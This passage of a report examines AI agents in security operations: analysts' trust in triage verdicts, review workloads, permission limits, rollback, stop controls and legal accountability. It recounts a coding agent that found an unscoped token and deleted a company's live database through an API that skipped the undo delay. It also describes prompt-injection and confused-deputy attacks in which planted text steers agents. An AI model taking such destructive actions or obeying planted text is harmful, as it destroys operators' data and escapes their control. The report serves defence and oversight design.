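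The emails came from a set of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono falsified some verdicts to give the analysts mistakes to catch. Every analyst's 25 emails included one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious, although only the aware group saw the labels. The false labels came with believable explanations. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

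The analysts earned up to $85 depending on their speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying an attack scored four times as much as correctly clearing a harmless email.

#### Finding attacks faster

The best-known result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure by assuming that analysts would read only the emails the agent flagged and that the agent would make no mistakes, as it had made none on the original 93 emails. The gain fell to 3.1 times if 20% of all emails were attacks, the agent missed 20% of those attacks, and 20% of the emails it flagged were harmless.

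That is still a large gain, but Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold improvement to not reading the other emails and only 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

In a marketing post on Microsoft's Defender blog, *Security Copilot in Defender*, cristinadagamah (2026) wrote that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone", omitting that the figure was a rate per minute. A 6.5-fold increase in the total is implausible, since the control group already found 79% of the attacks. The aware group found 88% with a perfect agent.

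#### Trusting a harmless verdict

Bono also compared how often analysts were wrong, depending on what the agent had said:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Verdict shown | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Clearing an attack | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, falsified | Flagging a harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Flagging a harmless email | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, falsified | Clearing an attack | 46% | 17% |

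The analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. When the agent wrongly accused a harmless email, 54% agreed, but 48% of the control group also thought those emails were malicious without any prompting. The aware group also spent about 53% longer on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.)

The agent's verdicts of "harmless" had a much stronger effect, and trusting wrong ones is the most dangerous form of automation bias for a SOC. Correct verdicts saved analysts from many false alarms, but analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent wrongly called harmless, compared with 17% without the agent.

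The analysts' behaviour was reasonable, because they had been told that 95% of harmless verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue. The falsified attack was also among 19 harmless emails in the later part of the queue, so the order may have made the analysts less careful. Bono compares the aware group with a control group that had neither the verdicts nor the order, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the order.

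The size of the effect is uncertain. Each analyst saw one attack falsely labelled harmless, so 46% means about 26 of 56 people and 17% means about nine of 52. A rough 95% range for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points, and even that is too narrow, because the mislabelled attacks came from only ten emails. A different ten might have been much easier or harder to recognise.

### Should a SOC close harmless verdicts unseen?

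Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, the current version of the agent in the trial, already works this way.

The trial doesn't support this conclusion. Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of the attacks, whereas closing those emails without review would catch none. The choice depends on whether catching those attacks is worth the analysts' time.

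Suppose 850 reported emails include 100 attacks, close to the share in Bono's original set. The agent flags 80 of the attacks and 20 harmless emails. That leaves 750 emails with a harmless verdict, 20 of which are attacks. Applying the error rates and average reading times from the trial gives:

| Emails with a harmless verdict | Attacks lost, of 20 | Harmless emails flagged, of 730 | Analyst time |
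|---|---|---|---|
| Closed unseen | 20 | 0 | None |
| Reviewed with the verdict shown | About 9 | About 100 | About 22 hours |
| Reviewed with the verdict hidden | About 3 | About 260 | About 30 hours |

In all three cases, analysts would also wrongly clear about ten of the 80 attacks that the agent had flagged correctly.

Reviewing the emails marked harmless takes roughly two hours for each extra attack caught, whether or not the analyst can see the verdict. Reviewing the flagged emails takes about four minutes per attack, so analysts should read those first. Two hours is reasonable for stopping an attack that would have given a thief someone's password, but harder to justify if the same analyst has a queue of unread alerts about payment servers.

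Whether review is worth the time depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. If it missed only one attack in 100, the same review with verdicts shown would take about 40 hours per attack caught, and closing the emails unseen would look much more sensible. Bono chose the 20% miss rate because it was close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. That rate may be too low for harder kinds of alert, since all five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues first tested missed at least 40% of attack alerts. A trial about emails also provides very little evidence on whether an agent can safely close identity or cloud alerts.

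Hiding the verdict is also hard, because analysts who know that the agent has cleared every email in a pile already know the verdict. A SOC would have to mix the cleared emails with flagged ones, which would lose the ordering that produced most of the time savings. The 17% figure comes from analysts who had no agent, so a partly hidden verdict might work less well.

One compromise is for analysts to handle the flagged emails first, then review a sample of the rest with some known attacks mixed in. They would have a reason to keep looking, and the SOC could measure how many of the known attacks they missed. Having people record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This would suit alerts where a wrong dismissal is especially harmful, but it saves little time.

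### Seven verdicts overruled at a university

Analysts seem much less deferential in a recent deployment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that two researchers built while working as analysts in a university's SOC. It ran on small local models, searched logs and drafted reports, but had no tool for changing anything. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets and made the final decision on each.

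The assistant and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and each time the assistant called the activity malicious while the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a public service that shows a computer its own internet address, which some password-stealing malware also does. The alert linked to an example of such malware as background reading, and the assistant wrote as if that malware had been found on the machine.

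The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The assistant treated this as an attack, while the analyst saw nothing left to do, and both views are reasonable.

The seven disagreements show that the analysts were willing to overrule the assistant, but in each case they dismissed an alarm it had raised. Of the 38 tickets that the assistant called benign, the analysts judged none malicious. These tickets may all have been harmless, but nobody independently checked them for missed attacks, and Bono's analysts had gone wrong on harmless verdicts. If the assistant and the analyst had both missed an intruder, the ticket would have counted as agreement.

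The analysts also knew things that the assistant didn't. Of the 40 tickets it called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those were the same alert, about a Cloudflare service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. This is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts were probably right in most cases, although, according to the alert, attackers use the service too.

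#### Evidence that analysts could check

At first, the assistant gave its search results as text, and hardly anyone used it. Analysts did not want to sign a report based on results a model might have invented, and one repeated every search by hand. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each source. Use rose from almost none of the SOC's tickets to nearly half in the last four weeks, though other improvements during that time may have helped.

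This makes a review quicker without asking the analyst to trust the model's wording. But a screenshot can only prove what a search returned, so an analyst who checks only the screenshots could still miss an attack if the assistant never ran the search that would have found it.

The analysts caught one invented detail, a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked just like a genuine finding, and one of them discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign of vigilance, which is fair, but we don't know how many invented details went unquestioned.

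Analysts chose whether to use the assistant, so they may have used it on tickets that suited it. The tool was also experimental and they used it at their own risk, which would make most people careful. By the last two weeks, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." It would be useful to know whether that analyst was still checking its work as closely.

### A benchmark with a vendor's product

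The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts working with and without an AI agent from the security company Dropzone AI. The 148 participants each investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Those with the agent finished the storage alert 45% faster and the login alert 61% faster.

The accuracy results are less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) says that assisted analysts were 22% and 29% more accurate. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that assisted analysts scored 97% on the storage alert, against 86% for unassisted analysts, and 85% against 81% on the login alert, which are relative improvements of about 13% and 5%. The two sources may measure accuracy differently, but the smaller figures are a better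 guide to how many more answers were right.

Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance says Dropzone AI had no influence over the content and that Alliance staff analysed the data.

The choice of alerts is a bigger problem for judging human approval. Both alerts had already been escalated, and the analysts had to confirm a malicious finding. Bono's analysts also handled malicious verdicts well. The benchmark is decent evidence that an agent speeds up an investigation, but it did not test whether analysts would notice an attack that the agent had dismissed.

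### How many approvals fit in a day

Even a careful reviewer can approve only so many actions. In the hypothetical SOC with 10,000 daily alerts, the detector flagged about 109. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 18 hours a day, or just over two eight-hour shifts.

Ten minutes is plausible for a simple ticket with an assistant's help. The three most frequent users in Banstola and colleagues' study had median closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. But a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes, according to *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by the security vendor Prophet Security. At that rate, 109 approvals would fill about ten shifts.

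Alerts also arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty, each approval takes exactly ten minutes, and the 109 alerts arrive at random through the day and night. The reviewer is busy 76% of the time, yet an alert waits about 16 minutes on average before review. Including the review, a decision takes about 26 minutes, nearly as long as the 29 minutes that CrowdStrike's average criminal intruder needed to reach a second system. If the number of alerts rose by a quarter, the average wait would be about 85 minutes. A SOC that staffs for the average day will therefore be slowest during a large attack, when alerts come in bursts.

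Many organisations could manage 109 approvals, but many others could not. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives reported volumes ranging from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand, but puts the median organisation at about 100. Fuchs calculates that a company with 4,500 daily alerts would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks to spend ten minutes on each.

Some teams have far less than ten minutes per alert. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey that the AI security company Crogl commissioned. The average organisation had seven people for 4,330 daily alerts and investigated 37% of them. If all seven did nothing else for eight hours, they would have about two minutes per investigated alert. A team with that workload that also had to approve an agent's actions would mostly approve them quickly.

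Canale compared human review with automatic action in a simulation of 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. Under the automatic policy, the system isolated the affected machine or account if the model's confidence in an attack was at least 80%, closed alerts the model classified as harmless, and sent the rest to a person. This reduced reviews to six a day and the median time to 8.9 minutes, but the SOC contained 17 attacks. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two affected harmless activity.

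The automatic policy lets the model both isolate machines and close alerts, which carry very different risks. Isolating machines quickly saved time but caused two mistakes a day, which people would notice. Closing alerts saved far more reviews but let attacks through. A SOC could allow the quick isolations and still have a person review every alert the model would close. By Canale's figures, that would leave about 60 reviews a day, or ten hours of work at ten minutes each. Canale did not test this combination, and the reviewers would see the same kind of "harmless" verdict that misled nearly half of Bono's analysts.

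## Permissions, fixed limits and reversal

A reviewer with two minutes per alert will approve some harmful actions, so organisations also need limits that apply whatever the model proposes. These limits start with the agent's credentials, meaning the account, token or key it uses to log in to other systems. If its credentials don't allow it to disable accounts, neither a mistake nor text planted by an attacker can make it disable one directly.

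### How an agent holds authority

Agents usually get their authority in one of three ways:

| Credential | What the agent can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account | Whatever an administrator has allowed that account | Access builds up if nobody removes it |
| A borrowed user account or session | Whatever that user can do | The logs may not show whether the person or the agent acted |
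| A shared service key | Whatever the key allows | It works for anyone who finds it |

Customers who set up Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent can give it its own new identity, which Microsoft recommends, or connect it to an existing user account. According to Microsoft's general guide to security agents, the new identity option is currently available only for agents that Microsoft built.

Giving an agent its own account makes its actions easier to trace, but the agent may keep access it no longer needs. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, its access lasts only for the request, whereas Microsoft describes the access of an agent with its own user identity as "persistent, accumulative". If somebody shares a folder with such an agent for an investigation in March, the agent may still be able to read it in November.

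For identity alerts, the triage agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts. These permissions let it close an alert but not disable an account.

### The confused deputy

People can also use an agent's permissions to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, which makes the agent a confused deputy. One way is to plant text in the logs it reads. Another is to ask it directly.

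*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. The directory also held the billing file, which ordinary users could not change. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permissions and not the user's.

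*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a modern version, in which an employee who can't access the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so the database returns the salaries. Similarly, a junior analyst who isn't allowed to disable accounts could ask a containment agent to disable one.

One agent can also misuse another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious search agent with no access to a smart lock sent every other agent the message "Help me unlock the front door". The agent that controlled the lock then unlocked the door. The researchers found that planted text could trigger the same kind of attack without a malicious agent.

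The security company AppOmni found a similar weakness in the agents of ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support tickets. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow put its agents in the same team by default and let them find and call each other. The agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, not the person who wrote the text they were reading. An employee with few permissions could therefore plant instructions in a record and wait for an administrator to ask an agent about it.

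*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. This would stop the salary request, because the employee is part of the chain. It might not stop the ServiceNow attack, because the administrator has the required permissions and the attacker only wrote some text.

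*Conflux* (2026) uses a broader test, under which an action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked the right to take it. The test covers planted text, but a SOC could hardly apply it literally. Attackers have no right to disable accounts, yet they influence nearly every containment decision because their activity is the evidence. A SOC would have to decide which influences count. For example, it might let a login time recorded by its own server justify a lockout but ignore a reason that the attacker typed into a form.

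### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. The agent was not a SOC agent and nobody was attacking the company, but a containment agent with an equally powerful credential could do the same kind of damage.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS lost its reservation system for more than 30 hours, according to IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026).

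A company called Railway hosted the database and described the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume would help. On the user's machine, it found a long-lived Railway token that gave access to everything in the account, and it used the token to send one deletion request. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

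Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the volume at once and made the backups look unavailable. The API documentation warned that such deletions were permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a loss in mid-April, a Railway employee told another customer that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

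Sources disagree about whether the data was fully recovered. IANS wrote on 4 May that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and still had significant gaps in its data. Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April. The account of Railway's recovery is more convincing, since Crane had been publicly criticising Railway and had little reason to help the company. IANS may have been describing what PocketOS did before the recovery.

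A token limited to a test environment would have prevented the deletion. If the 48-hour delay had also applied to the API, PocketOS could probably have restored the database within minutes.

### What each limit leaves open

#### Least privilege and expiring credentials

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. A triage agent might be able to read logs and manage alerts, while a separate containment agent can isolate laptops but not servers. If an access token expires after an hour, a thief who finds it a week later can't use it.

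Time-limited access is harder to arrange for an agent that runs day and night. If a customer connects the triage agent to an existing user account, Microsoft recommends setting the account to expire far in the future, because the agent stops working when its login expires. Such an account also doesn't work with Privileged Identity Management or Temporary Access Pass, two Microsoft tools for granting time-limited access. The agent may therefore have longer-lasting access than the administrators who supervise it.

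In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should check an agent's authority at every tool call instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. Checking every call lets a company withdraw a permission during a task.

None of this prevents an agent from misusing a permission it needs. An agent allowed to manage alerts can dismiss one about a real attack. Expiring tokens also do little against fast mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took a single request, and a token that lasted an hour would have allowed thousands.

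#### Lists of protected assets

A company can list accounts and machines that its automated defences must leave alone. In Microsoft Defender, whose attack disruption feature contains threats automatically, administrators can exclude users, groups of devices and internet addresses. Instead of excluding a group of devices, they can require approval for some or all remediation actions on it.

However, Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. An intruder who reaches an excluded server is safe from automatic containment.

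A list can also have gaps. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, excluding an account does not protect it from responses triggered by customers' own detection rules. A company that lists its payment server may also forget to list the directory server that checks the payment server's passwords.

Partial containment is an alternative to full exemption. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes a Defender feature that adapts containment to a device's role. This approach could cut an attacker's connection to a server while leaving the server's main service running, if the software can identify which connections the service needs.

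#### Caps on the number of actions

A cap stops an agent from repeating a mistake indefinitely. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound it with further actions based on it. If the agent can isolate only five machines an hour, a person has a chance to intervene before the sixth.

The number of machines isolated is a poor measure of harm on its own. In the earlier example of four login servers, isolating two was enough to stop logins across the company, so a cap of five would not have helped. A better rule would allow the agent to isolate only one login server at a time. Caps also have to cover all agents together, or ten agents with a limit of five each can isolate 50 machines.

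An attacker can exploit a cap by setting off five false alarms and then starting the real attack. A cap also slows the response when malware really is on 50 machines. The agent could ask a person to raise the cap when it reaches the limit, but that brings back the delay.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A series of actions can be harmful even if each would pass a check by itself.

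#### Rules outside the model

An ordinary program can control which alerts a model may resolve. Because the program doesn't interpret the text of the alert, a false explanation in that text can't change the rule.

Canale tested this approach in the simulated company where Gemini 4 had erased 12 of 39 detected attacks. In the restricted version, some rare and severe warnings and all alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. Gemini 4 judges the rest and can close an alert only if it is at least 90% confident that the activity is harmless. Otherwise, the alert goes to analysts.

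Canale generated several versions of the company, called worlds, each with its own events and attacks:

| Test | Attacks that reached analysts | False positives a day | Attacks erased by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three worlds, no model | 61% | 17.8 | n/a |
| First three worlds, Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 of 25 |
| Three fresh worlds, Gemini 4 | 57% | 5.8 | 4 of 23 |

On the first three worlds, the detection software caught 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 removed two-thirds of the false positives without removing any of those 25 attacks, a much better tradeoff than in the unrestricted test.

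The rules produced only part of the improvement. Canale found that the largest gain came from better detection software, which links events across related accounts and machines. It often raised several alerts about the same attack, so the attack could still be caught if one alert was wrongly dismissed. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The confidence requirement kept four attacks from being missed but added 2.5 false positives a day. Letting high-risk alerts bypass the model reduced model calls by 19% but changed no decisions, because the rules would have overridden the model on those alerts anyway.

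The effect of the confidence requirement also depends on the model. Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the small Qwen model, trained once on labelled examples. The Qwen model's confidence was always 90%, which met the requirement, and it erased 15 of the 25 attacks.

The system did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. On the first three worlds, it detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its detection rules, but only 17% (14 of 81) of the types that Canale had held out. For most of these misses, the detection software never raised an alert for the model to review, so limiting what the model could close would not have prevented them.

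#### Containment that expires

If an agent's blocks expire automatically, a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices it. But a real attacker also regains access when the block expires. If the block lasts an hour and alerts wait 85 minutes for review, as in the busy queue described earlier, this happens before an analyst has looked at the case. The expiry time therefore has to be longer than the slowest likely review. An agent that can renew its own blocks also needs a limit on renewals, or a temporary block can become permanent.

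Some products do not end containment automatically by default. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes staff re-enabling an account or releasing a device after they finish investigating.

A containment order can also take effect long after the agent sends it. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* reports that Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline machine for up to three days. A laptop shut down on Friday evening could lose its connection on Monday morning, even if an analyst cleared the alert over the weekend but didn't cancel the order. Any expiry timer should start when the isolation takes effect, and clearing the alert should cancel pending orders.

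#### Tested rollback

A company should test rollback through the same interface the agent uses. A test in Railway's dashboard would have succeeded, because only the API lacked an undo. The test should also include the systems that depend on the restored one, and measure how long they take to recover.

The agent must not be able to delete the backups. IANS recommends keeping them off site, in a form nobody can alter, and out of reach of both the live system and the agent's credentials. Otherwise one bad request can delete both the data and its backups.

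Rollback doesn't reverse every effect of an action, and it works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A 48-hour undo period is ample for a deleted database, because customers report the problem at once, but too short for a deleted archive that nobody tries to open for a month.

#### A stop control

A stop control should halt an agent's current work and prevent it from starting more. The people on duty must be able to use it. Microsoft lets only users with the Security Administrator role pause or remove its triage agent. This prevents an intruder with an ordinary account from switching it off, but it could leave a junior analyst on a weekend shift looking for someone with the right role.

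Stopping one agent may not stop the others it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone terminates the agent supervising them. It also says that the system must interrupt working agents when someone withdraws permission during a task, which it won't do if it checks permissions only at the start. A company should therefore test its stop control while several agents are working. The test should include orders that other software has already accepted, such as an order to isolate a laptop when it comes online.

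Stopping a triage agent also leaves its alerts for someone else to handle. To use the agent, customers have to turn off any older rules that automatically resolve the same alerts, because the agent ignores resolved ones. If they pause the agent without turning those rules back on, analysts will receive the whole queue. A SOC that hasn't planned for this may hesitate to stop an agent even when it suspects something is wrong.

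A stop control can't undo what an agent has already done, and it works only if someone uses it. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion once the request was sent. In the OpenAI case in June, people had time to stop the test but decided they didn't need to.

### Widening authority on evidence

Before giving an agent authority to act, a SOC can have it investigate real alerts and record what it would have done, using tools that can't change anything. Analysts handle the same alerts as usual without seeing the agent's verdicts, since those could influence their own. The SOC then examines the cases where the agent and the analysts disagreed.

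This is a safe way to find obvious problems, such as an agent that tries to isolate the backup server every night. But the analysts' decisions aren't a perfect standard, and many alerts may have no human decision to compare against. Because the agent's actions aren't carried out, you also can't see how other systems would respond to a real isolation.

If the results are good, the SOC can let the agent close one kind of alert and have people recheck a random sample of its closures.

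#### Three hundred clean closures

Suppose reviewers check 300 random closures and find no missed attacks. If a share *m* of all closures are really attacks, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − *m*)^300.

This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the share of closures that are missed attacks. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives a quick approximation of this bound.

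A 1% miss rate would still mean 1,000 missed attacks in 100,000 closures. At ten minutes each, the 300 checks take 50 hours. To lower the bound to 0.01%, or ten misses in 100,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean checks, which would take one analyst about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work.

Reviewers can also overlook attacks. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict caught 54% of the attacks. If reviewers caught attacks at that rate, the upper bound after 300 apparently clean checks would be about 1.8% rather than 1%.

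A SOC also can't keep drawing new samples until one contains no missed attacks. If 1% of closures are missed attacks, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. With ten such samples, the chance that at least one contains none is about 40%. The team should decide the sample size in advance and count every result.

#### Rare attacks need a second test

When attacks are rare, a sample with no wrongly closed alerts is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an agent that closes every alert without reading it has a 97% chance of passing the 300-closure test.

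The SOC therefore also needs to test the agent on known attacks. If the agent catches all of 300 independently staged attacks, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of attacks it misses. In a SOC that receives ten attacks among 100,000 alerts, that means an average of at most 0.1 missed attacks instead of 1,000. Both tests require the same number of checks, but the second directly measures how well the agent recognises attacks.

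Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty. Canale's result of no erased attacks out of 25 has an upper bound of about 11%, so four erased out of 23 on the fresh worlds is not very surprising. The staged attacks should also include types new to the agent, since Canale's trained models did worse on those.

#### Widening and narrowing by type of alert

The SOC should test the agent separately on each type of alert. If 290 of the 300 sampled closures are phishing emails, the sample provides almost no evidence of how well the agent handles identity alerts, such as those for stolen accounts. If the agent passes the phishing test, the SOC could let it close phishing alerts while people continue to review identity alerts.

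For containment, the team can start by letting the agent isolate only ordinary laptops, and only for a limited time. People will report most of the mistaken isolations. But as in the earlier cost comparison, a good record on laptops would not justify giving the agent access to the payment server.

The team should also decide beforehand which events will reduce the agent's authority. For example, if the agent misses an attack, the team might suspend automatic closures for that type of alert until someone has found the cause and checked similar alerts that the agent closed.

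A new model, new instructions or a new tool can make earlier test results obsolete. Feedback can also change how an agent behaves. Analysts can teach Microsoft's triage agent how to classify later emails by saving a correction as a lesson. One mistaken lesson could lead it to close a whole group of phishing emails, so the SOC should repeat the known-attack tests after adding lessons and after a model update.

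## Who answers for an agent's action

Suppose an analyst saves a mistaken lesson in a triage agent, and the agent then closes a report of a phishing email that is later used to steal an employee's password. Nobody can fine an agent or make it pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies involved: the analyst, the manager who let the agent close reports without review, the software company that sold it, and the outside security provider, if one was running it.

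### Many hands

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for data protection (the ICO), financial conduct (the FCA), competition and consumer protection (the CMA) and communications (Ofcom). Its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is not a statement of policy, but it is a useful guide to how the four regulators think existing law applies to agents.

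The paper groups the risks under six headings: data protection, dependence on a single supplier, collusion between agents, bundling many steps into one, cyberattacks, and manipulation through personalised messages. It also describes fragmented accountability, or the "many hands problem", in which several companies each control part of a system, making it hard to say who is responsible for the result. ICAEW, an accountancy body, includes this problem among its seven risk areas.

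Bundling several decisions into one rapid sequence matters much more in a security operations center (SOC) than collusion, which is mostly about pricing and has little relevance there. An agent can read a customer's transactions, judge them suspicious, freeze the account and send a message within seconds, so it may do all of this without a person considering any of those decisions. Dependence on a supplier also matters, because it makes an agent harder to switch off.

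The DRCF suggests dividing preventive work along the supply chain. The company that makes the model can build in logging and emergency shutdown, the company that builds the agent can adapt these to its particular risks, and the organisation that uses the agent can supervise it and report problems. This is sensible, but each party may assume that another has done its part. Some companies and experts who responded to the DRCF's call for views pointed out that an error in one agent can spread through others, making its source hard to find.

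Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that hires an outside SOC is normally the controller. But if the provider also uses the company's alerts to train an agent for other clients, the provider is probably a controller for that use. The DRCF warns that it could become harder to establish who holds each role as agents combine datasets without human involvement.

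The DRCF also stresses data minimisation, which means using only the personal data a task needs. An agent checking an employee's login from Singapore has no obvious need for their medical records, even if access to all the employee's data would occasionally help.

### What each party answers for

All four regulators agree that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it. If a bank's agent isolates the payment server because of a false alarm, four parties may have to answer for it:

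| Party | What it controls | How it may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Whether to use the agent, and what it may do | To regulators and customers |
| The managers who approved it | The conditions and staffing | Personally, under some laws, if they failed in their duties |
| The outside security provider | Daily operation and supervision | To the bank under their contract, and sometimes to regulators |
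| The software vendor | Design, testing and updates | To its customer under their contract, and sometimes for defects or false claims |

These duties are separate. A contract can make the security provider repay some of the bank's losses, but it can't transfer the bank's regulatory duties.

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The case was a small claim about a chatbot's words and sets no binding precedent, but the argument would be even less convincing from a bank that had given its agent the power to freeze accounts.

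Recovering losses from a vendor can be difficult. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia let most of the case continue. The case did not involve an AI agent, but a company that buys one could face the same gap between its losses and the vendor's liability cap.

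New EU product liability rules cover software that vendors put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the vendor was careless. They don't cover a company's lost sales, so the bank would still have to rely on its contract.

### When software decides about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, the law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

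Article 22 could well cover freezing a customer's account, or firing an employee because an agent suspects them of theft. It probably wouldn't cover locking an employee out for an hour. Isolating a server isn't a decision about a person, and neither is dismissing most alerts, so Article 22 doesn't cover most of what a SOC agent does.

A recommendation can count as a decision if people nearly always follow it. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that the German company SCHUFA was making automated decisions when it produced credit scores that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent that only scores customers for money-laundering risk could be making the bank's decisions about them.

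A token reviewer doesn't solve this problem. Also in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found it hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A bank whose reviewers have two minutes per case might struggle to show that its reviews are more than symbolic too.

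Regulators have also fined companies over automated decisions. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had rejected credit card applications automatically and failed to explain the rejections properly when customers asked. Like the other two cases, this one involved software simpler than an AI agent.

The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and offer human review afterwards, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The DRCF describes human supervision as necessary for significant decisions, but UK law now allows many of them to be made without a person's prior approval. TechRound (2026) reports that on 31 March the ICO began consulting on new guidance.

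Reviews are harder to offer in money-laundering cases because the bank may not be able to tell the customer why it froze the account. Data protection law allows exceptions for preventing crime, so the customers who most need an explanation may not get one.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

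None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts. The Act will cover a system already in use on those dates only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, so it will matter a great deal whether that counts as a significant change.

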